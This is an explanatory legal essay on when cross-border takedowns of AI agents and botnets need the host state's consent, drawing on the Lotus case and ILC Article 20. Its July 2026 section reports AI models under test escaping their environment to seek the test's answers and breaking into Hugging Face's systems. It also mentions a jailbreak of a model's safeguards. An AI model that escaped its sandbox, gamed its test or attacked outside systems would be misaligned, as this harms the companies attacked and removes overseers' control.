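# Host-State Consent and Advance Authorization for Cross-Border Emergency Takedowns

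## What a cross-border takedown is and why the host state's permission matters

A takedown is any measure that stops a computer system from running or makes it inaccessible. For years, police have used takedowns against botnets, which are networks of infected computers that one operator controls remotely. The same measures could now be used against AI agents, which are systems that carry out long chains of actions with little or no human direction.

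A takedown crosses a border when one state (the acting state) carries out, or wants to carry out, an operation against a system whose servers are physically in another (the host state). The host state's permission, or consent, is the least disputed legal basis for the acting state to take part. Many takedowns do not need that consent. Whether it is needed depends on whose officials act and where, not on how much damage the measure does.

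### Forms of takedown

The mildest form of takedown happens without government involvement, when a hosting company or an AI developer learns that a customer's system is doing harm and suspends the account, as its contract with the customer allows.

A state can also order a company within its jurisdiction to do the same. The company's engineers still make the change, but under threat of a penalty, and customers in many countries may lose the service.

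If no company can or will help, the host state may act at a foreign government's request, using its own police and courts under its own law. The 2014 operation against the GameOver Zeus botnet relied on such help from other states. According to Botconf's *How to Dismantle a Botnet* (2014), a conference presentation on the law of such operations, American investigators invoked mutual legal assistance treaties with the United Kingdom and Luxembourg, under which each state carries out investigative measures for the other. The coordinated server seizures took place in those two countries and in Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Ukraine.

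Foreign officials may instead act remotely, logging in from their own country to a machine abroad and disabling what is running on it. They may not know which country the machine is in. *Transnational Government Hacking* (2020) explains that since 2016, American judges have been able to issue a warrant for a remote search when technical means conceal the device's location. Although a search doesn't disable anything, it raises the same border problem, and the officials involved can face consequences. Motherboard reported that Russia's security service filed charges against the FBI in 2002 for remotely taking data from servers in Chelyabinsk.

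Most intrusive of all, foreign officials may go to the data centre in person and pull the machine out of its rack.

This order ranks interventions by how much they intrude on the host state's authority. Ranking them by disruption would give a different order. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that an intervention at any technical level can be narrow or broad, from disconnecting a single chip to an entire data centre. A company that cuts the power to a building may do far more harm than foreign police who delete one program, but only the police need the host state's permission.

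### Enforcement jurisdiction and the Lotus judgment

Enforcement jurisdiction is a state's power to carry out its laws by official acts such as arrest, search and seizure. It normally ends at the state's borders unless another state permits such acts on its territory. The classic authority for this is the Lotus case. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer Lotus and the Turkish steamer Boz-Kourt collided on the high seas, and eight people from the Turkish ship died. When the Lotus reached Istanbul, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and later convicted him. France argued that Turkey needed a positive rule of international law entitling it to prosecute, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute as long as no rule prohibited it.

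The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey in *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927). It said that without a permissive rule from custom or treaty, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Inside its own territory, however, a state has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws and its courts to people, property and acts abroad. Turkey could prosecute Demons because it had arrested him in Turkey. Under the same reasoning, it would have been unlawful for Turkish police to seize him in Marseille.

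The judgment's restriction on official acts abroad still stands, although other parts of the judgment have been rejected. Serdy (2026) recounts how three treaties, beginning in 1952, reversed the result for collisions at sea, so that only the accused's flag state or state of nationality may now prosecute. Lawyers have also largely abandoned the broad "Lotus principle", that states may do whatever no rule forbids, although Rosenberg (2023), in *Seizing the Means of Disruption*, finds that states fall back on it in cyberspace because they have nothing clearer. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, repeats the restriction in Rule 11. The rule, quoted in *Data Extraterritoriality*, makes exceptions only for a specific allocation of authority under international law and for the valid consent of the foreign government.

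Applied to takedowns, the distinction gives these results:

| Form of takedown | Who acts, and where | Does it need the host state's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| A provider suspends its own customer | A company, under its contract | No |
| A state orders a company within its jurisdiction to act | Officials at home; the company carries out the order | Generally no |
| The host state acts at a foreign request | The host state's officials, at home | The host state decides for itself; no foreign official acts |
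| Foreign officials act remotely | Officials at home, with effects on a machine in the host state | Yes on most states' stated views, with some dispute |
| Foreign officials act on the spot | Foreign officials in the host state | Yes |

An order to a company is a less clear-cut case than the table suggests when the company must switch off machines in another country. The ordering state acts at home, against a firm it can fine, but the machines are subject to another state's law, and that state may object or even forbid the firm to comply. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime covers a company's consent to let foreign police read stored data, which is a separate matter from stopping a system.

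The disagreement among states is about remote action by officials. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts their positions into three groups. France and the African Union treat any unauthorised access to infrastructure on a state's territory as a violation of its sovereignty. The Tallinn Manual and most Western and like-minded states require an effect, which can be physical damage, loss of functionality, or interference with inherently governmental functions. The United Kingdom does not accept that a free-standing rule of sovereignty has yet formed in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided a clear position.

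The difference between the first two groups matters most for spying, which leaves the target running. A takedown is meant to stop something from working, so it would probably count as a violation under the effects test too. An acting state might reply that deleting a rogue program leaves the host's machine working better than before. That is a fair point about damage, but it does not answer the other part of the test, which concerns governmental functions, because police work is a core governmental function.

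State practice does not fit neatly into any of these positions. Rosenberg examines the 2021 operations against the EMOTET botnet and the HAFNIUM intrusions, and argues that states are quietly expanding their enforcement jurisdiction without adequate regard for territorial sovereignty or the rights of the people whose machines they enter. *Government Hacking to Light the Dark Web* describes law professor Ahmed Ghappour's warning that remote searches of computers abroad may breach the ban in customary international law on law enforcement without the host state's consent, and may expose the officials to prosecution.

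### The US order of June 2026

In the clearest recent case of a state stopping an AI system worldwide without asking any other state, the United States acted against a company in its own territory. On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. A small number of partners received Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, for defensive cybersecurity work. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce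 Department.

By its terms, the directive did not restrict American users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government was concerned about a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and that a power to block unsafe deployments should rest on a transparent statutory process.

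*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to users globally. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter on requests and answers, that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

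The order's legal basis was uncertain, but only under American law. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the department has published neither the directive nor its legal basis. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the lawyer Alan Rozenshtein's argument that this was the first use of export controls against a live model, and that it remains unsettled whether remote access to a model counts as an "export". Dedicated law would have helped, but little exists. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

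Officials in Washington wrote to an American company, and the company changed its own service. People all over the world lost access, but no American official acted on foreign soil, so the United States didn't need any host state's permission. The United States used the same freedom that the Lotus judgment left to Turkey, but on a far larger scale.

The method works only while one company controls every running copy and one government controls the company. Open weights break the first condition. Weights are the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model independently. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did this in July 2026 when it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. An order from Beijing to Z.ai would not have switched that copy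 off. Theft has the same effect, except that the developer may not know about it. Kurosaki notes that stolen weights cannot be recalled, and that whoever holds them can remove the safeguards. The second condition fails when the provider's staff and assets are in a country whose government will not act, because no other government can enforce an order against it. In all these cases someone has to act on the machine itself, which is in a host state.

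### The incident of July 2026

Finding the machine can take longer than the emergency lasts. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an AI system broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. The company contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company still did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with none.

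OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the attack had come from its own models. They were being tested for their ability to exploit software flaws when they escaped a closed test environment and went looking for the test's solutions. OpenAI had been slow to discover this. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI, and found the breach of its own test environment on 19 July. It realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident only on 20 July, eleven days after the attack began, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

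Tracing where the attack ran took longer still. The models had used accounts on four outside services, one of them as a relay. They launched the main attack from an endpoint that a customer of another company, Modal Labs, had left unsecured on Modal's platform. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported on 29 July that Hugging Face had just amended its account to make clear that Modal's own infrastructure was never compromised, and that OpenAI had still not publicly named the four services. The reported number of attackers also changed. First accounts described a single system straying from its task, but by late August, Perez writes, investigators had established that some 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and 700 had joined the attack.

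Consent played no part in ending this incident, because Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems and OpenAI controlled the models. But a government that wanted to stop the attacker at its source on 14 July would have needed to know what kind of model it was. If it was a hosted model, an order to the developer from its home state would have been enough. If it was an open-weight model, someone would have had to find the servers and ask the state where they were located for permission. No outsider could have said which kind it was, let alone named the state. The incident was also not isolated. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reported in September that, after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their agents had also hacked companies during tests.

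### An invented case with four states

Suppose State A's investigators have traced an AI agent that copies itself from machine to machine to a data centre in State B. A company based in State C runs the data centre, and the hardware running the agent also serves a ministry of State D.

State A's quickest option is to phone the company and ask it to suspend the customer. This needs no state's consent, but the company may refuse or be unable to tell the agent's processes from those of its other customers. State C can order the company to act, but State A can do so only if the company has staff or assets in State A. State B can send its own police to the data centre at State A's request. If State A wants its own specialists to disable the agent, remotely or on site, it needs State B's permission. Under Article 20 of the ILC Articles, the International Law Commission's 2001 text on state responsibility,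 that permission can make lawful an act that would otherwise wrong State B. It does not by itself remove State D's interest in keeping its ministry online.

Without permission, State A would have to rely on countermeasures, necessity or self-defence. Countermeasures are available only if State B has itself broken international law. Necessity requires a grave and imminent peril, and Kurosaki calls the plea narrow and contested. According to Rosenberg, most cyber operations fall far short of the physical impact that would justify self-defence.

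Consent is easier to defend than any of these, but it takes time to obtain. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, describes international police cooperation as typically impossible with adversaries and cumbersome even with allies, and proposes criteria to simplify and standardise consent to takedowns. The delay matters because by the time State B answers, some of the copies may be running in a fifth country whose consent State A has not yet requested.

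## How consent makes a foreign operation lawful

Under Article 20 of the ILC Articles, a state that has validly consented to a "given act" by another state cannot treat the act as a wrong against itself, to the extent that the act "remains within the limits of that consent". The International Law Commission (2007) explained these phrases in its official commentary, adopted with the articles in 2001.

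The articles are not a treaty and do not formally bind anyone, but courts and governments still use them. Paddeu and Tams (2022), in *Encoding the law of State responsibility with courage and resolve*, count 38 decisions since 2001 in which the International Court of Justice faced questions of responsibility. The Court cited the articles in 13 of those decisions, and its reasoning follows their structure even where it does not cite them.

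### The elements of Article 20

Consent under Article 20 permits one act or course of conduct without changing the underlying rule. This is narrower than an agreement by two states to end or suspend a treaty between them. When State B lets State A's specialists into the data centre, the rule against foreign police work on State B's territory still binds State A, but the permission displaces it for that occasion. Under Article 27, the rule applies in full again once the permission ends. The International Law Commission called this sort of consent "a daily occurrence", and its examples include transit through a state's airspace and official investigations on its territory.

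State B can consent beforehand or while the operation is under way. If it approves only afterwards, it waives its claim over an act that was wrongful when State A did it. Consent is valid only if someone with authority to speak for State B gave it freely, and error, fraud, corruption or coercion can invalidate it. State B must also have actually expressed its consent. State A cannot presume consent on the grounds that State B would have agreed if asked.

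Only a state's consent counts under Article 20. The company that runs the data centre may willingly give State A a password, but it cannot waive State B's right to exclude foreign officials from its territory. Private consent does have legal effects under some other rules, but those effects come from the rules themselves and not from Article 20. For example, an investor who agrees to arbitration under the main convention on investment disputes suspends its home state's right to take up the claim. State B also cannot consent on behalf of State D, because Article 20 operates only between the consenting state and the acting state.

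### Who must prove consent

Suppose State B later denies having agreed to the operation. The articles contain no rules of evidence, but the International Law Commission described the general position in its commentary to Chapter V, which covers consent and the other circumstances precluding wrongfulness. State B, as the claimant, must first establish State A's responsibility by showing that State A's officials did something on State B's territory that conflicts with an international obligation. If State A replies that it had permission, State A must prove it.

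The Commission reasoned that often only the state pleading the excuse knows all the facts behind it. That makes good sense for a military aircraft that strays across a border in a storm, since only the crew knows how bad conditions were in the cockpit. It is less convincing for consent, because State B also knows what it agreed to. A better reason for the same result is that a state sending officials abroad can get written permission first, whereas State B would struggle to prove that nobody in its government ever said yes.

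State A must also prove that it stayed within the limits of State B's consent. A recorded call in which a State B official said "go ahead" might prove that there was consent without showing what it covered.

### How far the permission extends

The International Law Commission gave two military examples of the limits of consent. A state that lets another state's commercial aircraft fly over its territory has not agreed to flights carrying troops and military equipment. If a state lets foreign troops stay for a fixed period, their presence becomes wrongful when that period ends.

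In the invented case, suppose State B sends State A this message: "You may isolate the server running the agent within the next 48 hours." Isolating a server means cutting its network connections so that nothing on it can communicate with the outside. If State A's specialists then do this, remotely or on site, the act is lawful towards State B.

Copying the server's contents differs from isolating it because copying gives State A the data. State A might answer that its specialists cannot isolate the agent without reading the list of running programs and perhaps some logs. The permission can reasonably be read to cover what isolation requires, but not an image of the whole disk, which would include the files of State D's ministry. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2587th meeting* (1999) records Sreenivasa Rao's argument that consent could not serve as a basis for incidental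 or ancillary wrongdoing, and that its object and purpose had to be spelled out precisely in each case.

Deleting the model's weights goes even further beyond what State B allowed. An engineer can reconnect an isolated server in minutes, but deleted weights may be impossible to recover, and State B may have wanted them as evidence against whoever launched the agent. Unless both governments understood "isolate" to include erasing, State A would need to ask for consent again.

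State A is most likely to skip the request that State B would find hardest to refuse, which is to extend the operation to a second data centre. The agent has copied itself across town, the same specialists are ready with the same tools, and State B has no obvious reason to say no. But the message named only one server, and the Commission refused to treat the likelihood that a state would have agreed as consent. If the second data centre is instead in a fifth state, State B's permission has no effect there.

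An operation that exceeds the host state's consent is unlawful only in the part that exceeds it, because Article 20 covers an act "to the extent that" it stays within the consent. If State A's specialists isolate the server as agreed and then copy its disk without consent, the isolation remains lawful and State B has a claim only over the copying.

Breaching a condition attached to consent does not always make the operation itself unlawful. The Commission gives the example of a visiting force that must pay rent for the facilities it uses. Failing to pay is wrongful, but it does not turn the force into an army of occupation. By the same logic, if State B required a written report within a week and State A never sent one, State A would breach that duty, but the takedown would still have been lawful.

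However, the Commission wrote that breaking a condition "will not necessarily" take the conduct outside the consent, which implies that sometimes it will. Suppose State B had required one of its own technicians to approve every command, or had told State A to keep the ministry's programs running. Those conditions govern how the operation is carried out, so it is hard to treat them like a requirement to pay rent. The commentary gives no test for distinguishing the two kinds of condition, so a host state that regards a condition as essential would do well to say so in the permission.

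### Defence to a breach, or no breach at all

Lawyers disagree about what consent does in theory. Some treat it as a defence, so State B's permission justifies an act by State A's officials that international law forbids. Others treat the absence of consent as an element of the wrong, so an operation with consent needs no justification, just as entering a house at the owner's invitation is not trespass.

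The International Law Commission was divided. Roberto Ago, who led its work on state responsibility until 1979, held that consent suspends the obligation. In June 1999 James Crawford, the last of Ago's successors, proposed deleting the article on consent. According to the Commission's record, he used civil aviation as an example. An aircraft may not fly over another state without that state's consent, so a flight with consent is not even potentially wrongful and needs no separate article to excuse it. Crawford wanted to treat consent as part of each rule that allows for it, in terms specific to that rule. Several members agreed, some for a more political reason. Kateka recalled how powerful states had abused claims of consent in Europe during the Second World War and in the Congo in 1960, and feared that the article would invite further abuse.

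Giorgio Gaja replied that Crawford's method would work for almost any defence. One could just as well say that a rule forbids overflight except in distress or self-defence, yet everyone treats those two as circumstances precluding wrongfulness. Gerhard Hafner doubted that every rule could include consent as one of its terms, and pointed out that the act might look wrongful to other states until someone established that the state had consented.

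The article on consent stayed in Chapter V. When France questioned its place there again, Crawford (2001) replied in *Fourth report on State responsibility* that the Commission had chosen a broader view of the chapter and that governments had generally endorsed it. The report also describes consent and self-defence as justifications that make conduct lawful, unlike excuses such as force majeure.

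Scholars have continued to disagree about whether consent is a defence. *The Notion of Consent in Part One of the Draft Articles* (2014) lists Corten, Christakis, Bannelier, Ben Mansour, Szurek and Abass (*Consent Precluding State Responsibility*, 2004) among those who share Crawford's original position. The 2014 article rejects both Ago's account and Crawford's. One of its objections is that Crawford's account undermines a deliberate choice in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to make it cumbersome for two parties to a multilateral treaty to suspend it between themselves. Paddeu (2020), in *Military assistance on request and general reasons against force*, argues that consent is a defence, at least where one state uses force on another's territory. Vaughan Lowe, whom Abass cites, suggested that the Commission could have called all acts covered by Chapter V "wrongful but excused",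 though that would be an odd description of a takedown that State B had requested.

The most practical consequence is who bears the burden of proof. If the absence of consent is part of the wrong, State B, as claimant, should have to prove that it did not consent, whereas if consent is a defence, State A has to prove that State B consented. The Commission put the burden on State A by keeping consent in Chapter V.

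The answer may also affect whether compensation is due. Article 27 leaves open whether a state that relies on a circumstance precluding wrongfulness should compensate others for their material loss. In the 1999 debate, Crawford found it anomalous to require compensation for an act that consent had made lawful, and noted that states could make compensation a condition of consent. The Netherlands later asked the Commission to limit the clause to force majeure, distress and necessity. The final text has no such limit, but it does not entitle anyone to compensation either. If State B wants State A to pay for its companies' lost business, it should settle that before consenting.

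Crawford's original analysis fits the rule on takedowns well, because the Lotus judgment and the Tallinn Manual both include an exception for permission in the ban on enforcement abroad. Gaja's objection still has force, though, because the wording of a rule is a weak guide to who should have to prove what. State A cannot know which view a tribunal would take, so it would be unwise to send anyone into the data centre without proof of State B's agreement.

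### Peremptory norms and the use of force

Some acts remain unlawful even if State B consents to them. Under Article 26, nothing in Chapter V can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. The International Law Commission's list of clearly accepted peremptory norms consists of the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery, racial discrimination, crimes against humanity and torture, together with the right to self-determination. For instance, State B could not permit State A's officers to torture the agent's operator for a password. An earlier draft made this point in the article on consent, and Cyprus, Israel, Slovakia and Spain asked the Commission to restore it. Crawford replied that the word "valid" in Article 20 already covered it.

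Most takedowns are far from violating any of these norms. The one a takedown could violate is the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, whose gravest breaches amount to aggression. The Tallinn Manual treats a cyber operation as a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. Stopping a program or disconnecting a server falls well below that threshold. Disabling a data centre's cooling so that the building catches fire could reach it, and so could cutting off the systems that a hospital or a power grid depends on, if people died as a result. Sending soldiers to blow up the building plainly would. The law is unsettled on long outages that cost a great deal of money but break nothing.

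The consent requirement also applies when the target is a private criminal rather than the host state. In March 2026, the UN Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights (2026) wrote that the United States had violated Article 2(4) by threatening to use force against drug cartels in countries including Mexico and Colombia without those countries' consent.

In 1999 Crawford wrote that the Charter's rules on force were generally agreed to be peremptory, and under Article 26 consent cannot excuse a breach of such a rule. Yet governments regularly invite foreign troops to fight on their territory, and other states accept that they may. The International Law Commission briefly addressed this apparent conflict, writing that one state's consent may be relevant in applying some peremptory norms, and that a state may validly agree to a foreign military presence for a lawful purpose.

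The lawfulness of invited force is easy to explain if the absence of consent is part of the wrong. On this account, the Charter bans only force that the territorial state has not agreed to, so invited force is not a breach and Article 26 does not apply. Paddeu describes this as the mainstream answer but objects to its implication that force used with consent does no harm and needs no justification. In Paddeu's view, force always harms or threatens international peace. Butchard, in *Territorial integrity, political independence, and consent*, similarly distinguishes "intervention" from the use of force. If a state consents, there is no "intervention" against it, but another state is still using force on its territory.

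Treating consent as a defence gives weight to that harm, but Article 26 does not allow a defence to excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. One solution is to hold that only the prohibition of aggression, the term used in the Commission's list, is peremptory, and that the prohibition of lesser uses of force is not. Consent could then justify an invited operation without conflicting with Article 26, but this reading departs from the broader view that Crawford reported in 1999.

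Under either account, State A's position depends on whether it stays within what State B allowed. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the use of armed forces that are in another state by agreement but breach the agreement's conditions or stay after it ends. Few would apply this to a handful of engineers who copied a disk without asking. But if State B had agreed to let a military unit isolate one server, and the unit destroyed the building's power supply to be sure of stopping the agent, State B could complain of an unlawful use of force as well as a breach of its sovereignty.

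## Who can consent for a state

Recorded consent from an official in State B is of little use to State A if that official had no power to give it. No general rule of international law specifies which office may approve a foreign takedown, so State A has to reason from broader rules about who can speak for a state.

### Attribution and authority

Under the ILC Articles, whatever a state organ does in an official capacity counts as the state's own act, even when an official exceeds their powers. If a junior police officer in State B wrecks a company's servers during a search, State B is responsible even if the officer disobeyed orders.

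An officer whose acts are attributable to State B can't necessarily let State A's specialists into the data centre. Otherwise, any public employee could waive State B's right to keep foreign police out. The International Law Commission therefore separated authority to consent from attribution. Its example was Belgium's dispatch of troops to the Congo in July 1960, shortly after Congolese independence, which raised the question of whether a regional authority could consent to foreign troops or only the central government could. A regional authority's acts are attributable to the state, but the Commission pointed out that this doesn't settle whether the region can give that consent. That depends on the international rules about how a state expresses its will and, where those rules refer to it, on domestic law.

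A similar dispute arose in Mexico in April 2026. Two CIA officers and two investigators from the state of Chihuahua died when their convoy crashed on the way back from a raid on drug laboratories. *Sheinbaum weighs sanctions on Chihuahua state after CIA agents died* (Verza, 2026) reported that President Claudia Sheinbaum was considering sanctions against Chihuahua's government for letting the Americans take part, because only the federal government can approve such cooperation. The Mexican army had joined the operation, but Sheinbaum said the federal government did not know the Americans were there. According to The Rio Times' *Mexico's Sovereignty Test*, Chihuahua's governor claimed the defence ministry had known, and the president called this a lie.

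### Actual and apparent authority

Who can consent depends partly on the rule that the consent sets aside. The International Law Commission contrasted a search of embassy premises with the establishment of a military base. By treaty, only the head of the mission can let the local authorities into an embassy. A foreign base affects the host country's security and alliances for years, so one would expect consent from the government itself. Isolating one server for 48 hours is closer to the embassy search, while a standing licence to operate on State B's networks is closer to the base.

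The Commission referred to general principles of actual and ostensible authority for cases where no treaty names the office that can consent. Actual authority is the power a state's law and government have given an official. Ostensible, or apparent, authority is the power the state has led others reasonably to believe the official has. If State B's cyber agency has approved four earlier operations and nobody in the government objected, State A has good reason to rely on a fifth approval, even if a recent, unannounced reorganisation moved the power elsewhere. But the Commission also asked whether the acting state knew, or ought to have known, that the official lacked authority.

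If the United States argued that the army's presence made the raid look federally approved, Mexico's published law would make that hard to accept, since an intelligence service working in Mexico could hardly claim not to know it. Mexico Daily Post's *Sheinbaum confronts governor over CIA agent presence* (2026) quotes a constitutional provision, added in April 2025, that bars foreign interference in investigations "without the express authorization and collaboration of the Mexican State". The National Security Law limits foreign agents to exchanging information with the Mexican authorities.

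The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is a useful guide, although permission given over the phone is not a treaty. Under Article 7, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers represent their state without having to prove their authority. The International Court of Justice, in *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2006), applied the same rule to one-sided commitments and considered who else might make them. The Democratic Republic of the Congo relied on a speech in which Rwanda's justice minister told a UN commission that Rwanda would shortly withdraw its "past reservations" to treaties. One of those reservations kept genocide disputes out of the Court. Rwanda replied that a justice minister could not bind it.

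The Court rejected that reply, observing that states increasingly authorise others to bind them in specific fields, including technical ministers and "even certain officials". But the Congo's argument still failed, because a statement creates an obligation only if it is clear and specific, and the speech mentioned no particular treaty or date. A minister for digital affairs might therefore be able to approve State A's operation, but a statement that State B "supports all efforts" against the agent would be too vague to do so.

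Under Article 46 of the Convention, a state can invalidate its consent for breaking its own rules on who may conclude treaties only if the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A breach is manifest if it would be obvious to any other state acting normally and in good faith. This test is hard to meet. In 2017 the International Court of Justice treated a memorandum between Somalia and Kenya as a binding treaty. *The ICJ’s Judgement in Somalia v. Kenya and its Implications* (Chan, 2018) reports that the Court would not let Somalia rely on its internal rules, and saw no reason to think Kenya knew that a minister's signature might be insufficient. In an earlier case, Nigeria argued that Cameroon should have known that Nigeria's head of state could not commit the country without consulting the government. The Court answered that states have no general duty to follow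 legal and constitutional developments in other countries.

That answer would not help the United States much in Chihuahua. The other side has little reason to question a head of state's word because it carries authority automatically, unlike a provincial governor's. Under Article 47, a special restriction on a representative's authority counts only if the state notified its partners beforehand. If State B wants every takedown request to go through its foreign ministry, it should therefore tell other governments before an emergency.

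### Who might answer State A's call

In the invented case, State A may reach any of eight offices in State B. State B's own law decides what each can do, but the following is a reasonable starting assumption for most countries:

| Office in State B | What it could plausibly authorise | What it could not authorise alone |
|---|---|---|
| National cyber agency or incident response team | Exchange of technical data; supervised foreign help on networks it runs | Foreign officials disabling a private company's server, unless law or settled practice gives it that power |
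| Police contact point | Action by State B's own officers; forwarding the request | A search or takedown by foreign police |
| Prosecutor or judge | A search or seizure by State B's police, perhaps with foreign officers watching | Independent action by foreign officials, unless a statute provides for it |
| Telecoms regulator | An order to local networks to block traffic to the server | Foreign entry into the server |
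| Defence ministry | Foreign specialists on military networks | An operation in a civilian data centre |
| Foreign ministry | The operation itself, as far as State B's international rights are concerned | A search without a warrant that State B's law requires |
| Head of government | The same, with orders to other agencies to cooperate | Anything that State B's constitution reserves to courts or parliament |
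| Provincial government | Help from its own police; access to its own systems | Foreign official acts on its territory, unless the constitution gives it that power |

State A should be most careful with State B's cyber agency, the office most likely to answer at night. Its duty engineer may know which server is running the agent and may say "go ahead", meaning only that isolation is technically safe. State A's caller could easily mistake that for State B's permission.

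Veber (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Humanitarian Assistance*, distinguishes strategic consent, a state's general agreement to receive aid on its territory, from operational consent, which covers a particular type of aid in a particular area. A state can give the first without the second. In 2019, for example, the World Food Programme suspended food deliveries in Yemen after a dispute over its use of biometric data to identify recipients. For a takedown, State B's foreign ministry or head of government could decide whether State A's officials may act in State B at all, and its cyber agency could then specify the machine, the method and the hours. An engineer's approval of the method does not authorize State A's officials to act in State B.

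Junior officials occasionally have more power to consent than the table indicates. In the Savarkar arbitration of 1911, the tribunal treated a French gendarme's help with an arrest as France's implicit consent to it. Some treaties also designate contact points that must be reachable at any hour, but the duty to answer a request does not give an office the power to approve everything in it.

Getting consent from the right office need not take long. On 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin seized the national television station and announced they had overthrown the president. Benin's foreign ministry sent Nigeria a note verbale, a formal diplomatic message, asking for immediate air support. According to Nigeria's State House, in *President Tinubu commends Nigeria’s Armed Forces for protecting democracy in Benin Republic* (2025), Benin then asked for surveillance and rapid intervention under its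 own coordination, and for ground troops only on missions its command approved. Nigeria reported the same day that it had met all the requests. If a government can give written, limited consent to foreign military action during a coup, State B should be able to give it for the takedown of one server.

### Consent that breaks the host state's own law

Suppose State B's constitution forbids officials to enter a private server without a warrant, and its prime minister lets State A's specialists in without one. The traditional rule allows State A to rely on that permission without checking whether State B's domestic law allows it. Deeks (2013), in *Consent to the Use of Force and International Law Supremacy*, argues that State A should have to check, and calls permission accepted without that check "unreconciled consent". Deeks writes mainly about force, but suggests extending the argument to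 law enforcement and intelligence cooperation, which together cover most takedowns.

The argument rests on the property-law principle that nobody can give what they do not have. If State B's police may not enter a server without a warrant, State B cannot authorize State A to do so. For Deeks, this limit applies to the kind of action, not the amount. An invited army may bring hundreds more tanks than the host owns, but may not use a type of weapon that the host has renounced by treaty. By the same reasoning, State A could use better software than State B's police have, but not a method that State B's law forbids its own officers to use.

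To enforce this limit, Deeks proposes a "duty to inquire". State A would ask which of State B's laws govern the operation and whether State B could lawfully carry it out itself. State A could accept the answer if a reasonable state could read the law that way, and would not be liable for an honest, reasonable mistake. If State A never asked and the operation broke State B's law, State A would lose consent as a defence, and a later government of State B could bring a claim.

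Opinio Juris' *HILJ Symposium* (2013), a series of blog posts on the article, includes a two-part reply that accepts that unreconciled consent is a real and growing problem but attributes it to domestic law, which lets an official bind the state internationally while breaking its rules at home. The reply follows Judge Anzillotti's dissent in the 1933 Eastern Greenland case. Norway's foreign minister, Ihlen, had promised Denmark not to obstruct its claim to Greenland. Anzillotti wrote that Denmark did not have to concern itself with whether Norwegian law allowed the promise, and that Ihlen was responsible for obtaining any approval he needed before answering.

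There is also the practical objection that if asking for consent brings a duty to study the host's law, some states may stop asking and rely on broad claims of self-defence instead. Domestic law is often unclear even to the state's own courts. The second part of the reply, also in Opinio Juris, adds that Articles 46 and 47 concern whether an official is competent to consent, not whether the act consented to violates people's rights at home. They might help a state whose military intelligence chief made an agreement without authority, but not one whose prime minister lawfully speaks for it and approves an unlawful search.

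Deeks concedes that inquiries take time and that a host may resent them. State A would usually have to put its questions to the officials whose authority was in doubt. The duty would also make it harder to help states with strong protections for individual rights than states with weak ones. Deeks answers that this only upholds the promises those states have made to their citizens.

The reply describes the present law more accurately, and State A can't be expected to resolve questions about State B's constitution in an emergency. But State A still has a reason to ask about State B's law, because valid consent between governments does not protect individual officials from prosecution. According to Deeks, the United States reportedly relied on Italy's consent when its agents seized a terrorism suspect in Milan. Italy later convicted American and Italian officials over the abduction. As a modest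 precaution, State A could request one written sentence confirming that State B's law permits the operation and that any necessary warrant exists. Deeks cites a similar proposal for boundary treaties, under which a state would obtain an assurance that the treaty is constitutional instead of researching its partner's law.

### Rival governments

After a coup or a disputed election, State B may have two foreign ministers, one who invites State A in and one who refuses. Under the traditional test of effective control, whoever governs the population and territory speaks for the state, however they came to power. Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) describes an exception that has gained support since the 1990s, under which an elected government keeps its standing after losing control. The exception applies only to unconstitutional coups and to election results that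 a sitting government refuses to carry out, and generally only with a mandate from the UN Security Council or a credible regional organisation.

Haiti is the leading example of an intervention to restore an exiled president. After a military junta overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide, the Security Council authorised a US-led force in 1994 to make the generals leave. They gave way before the invasion, and Aristide returned to power. Because the Council had authorised the force, the intervention did not depend on whether an exiled president could consent alone.

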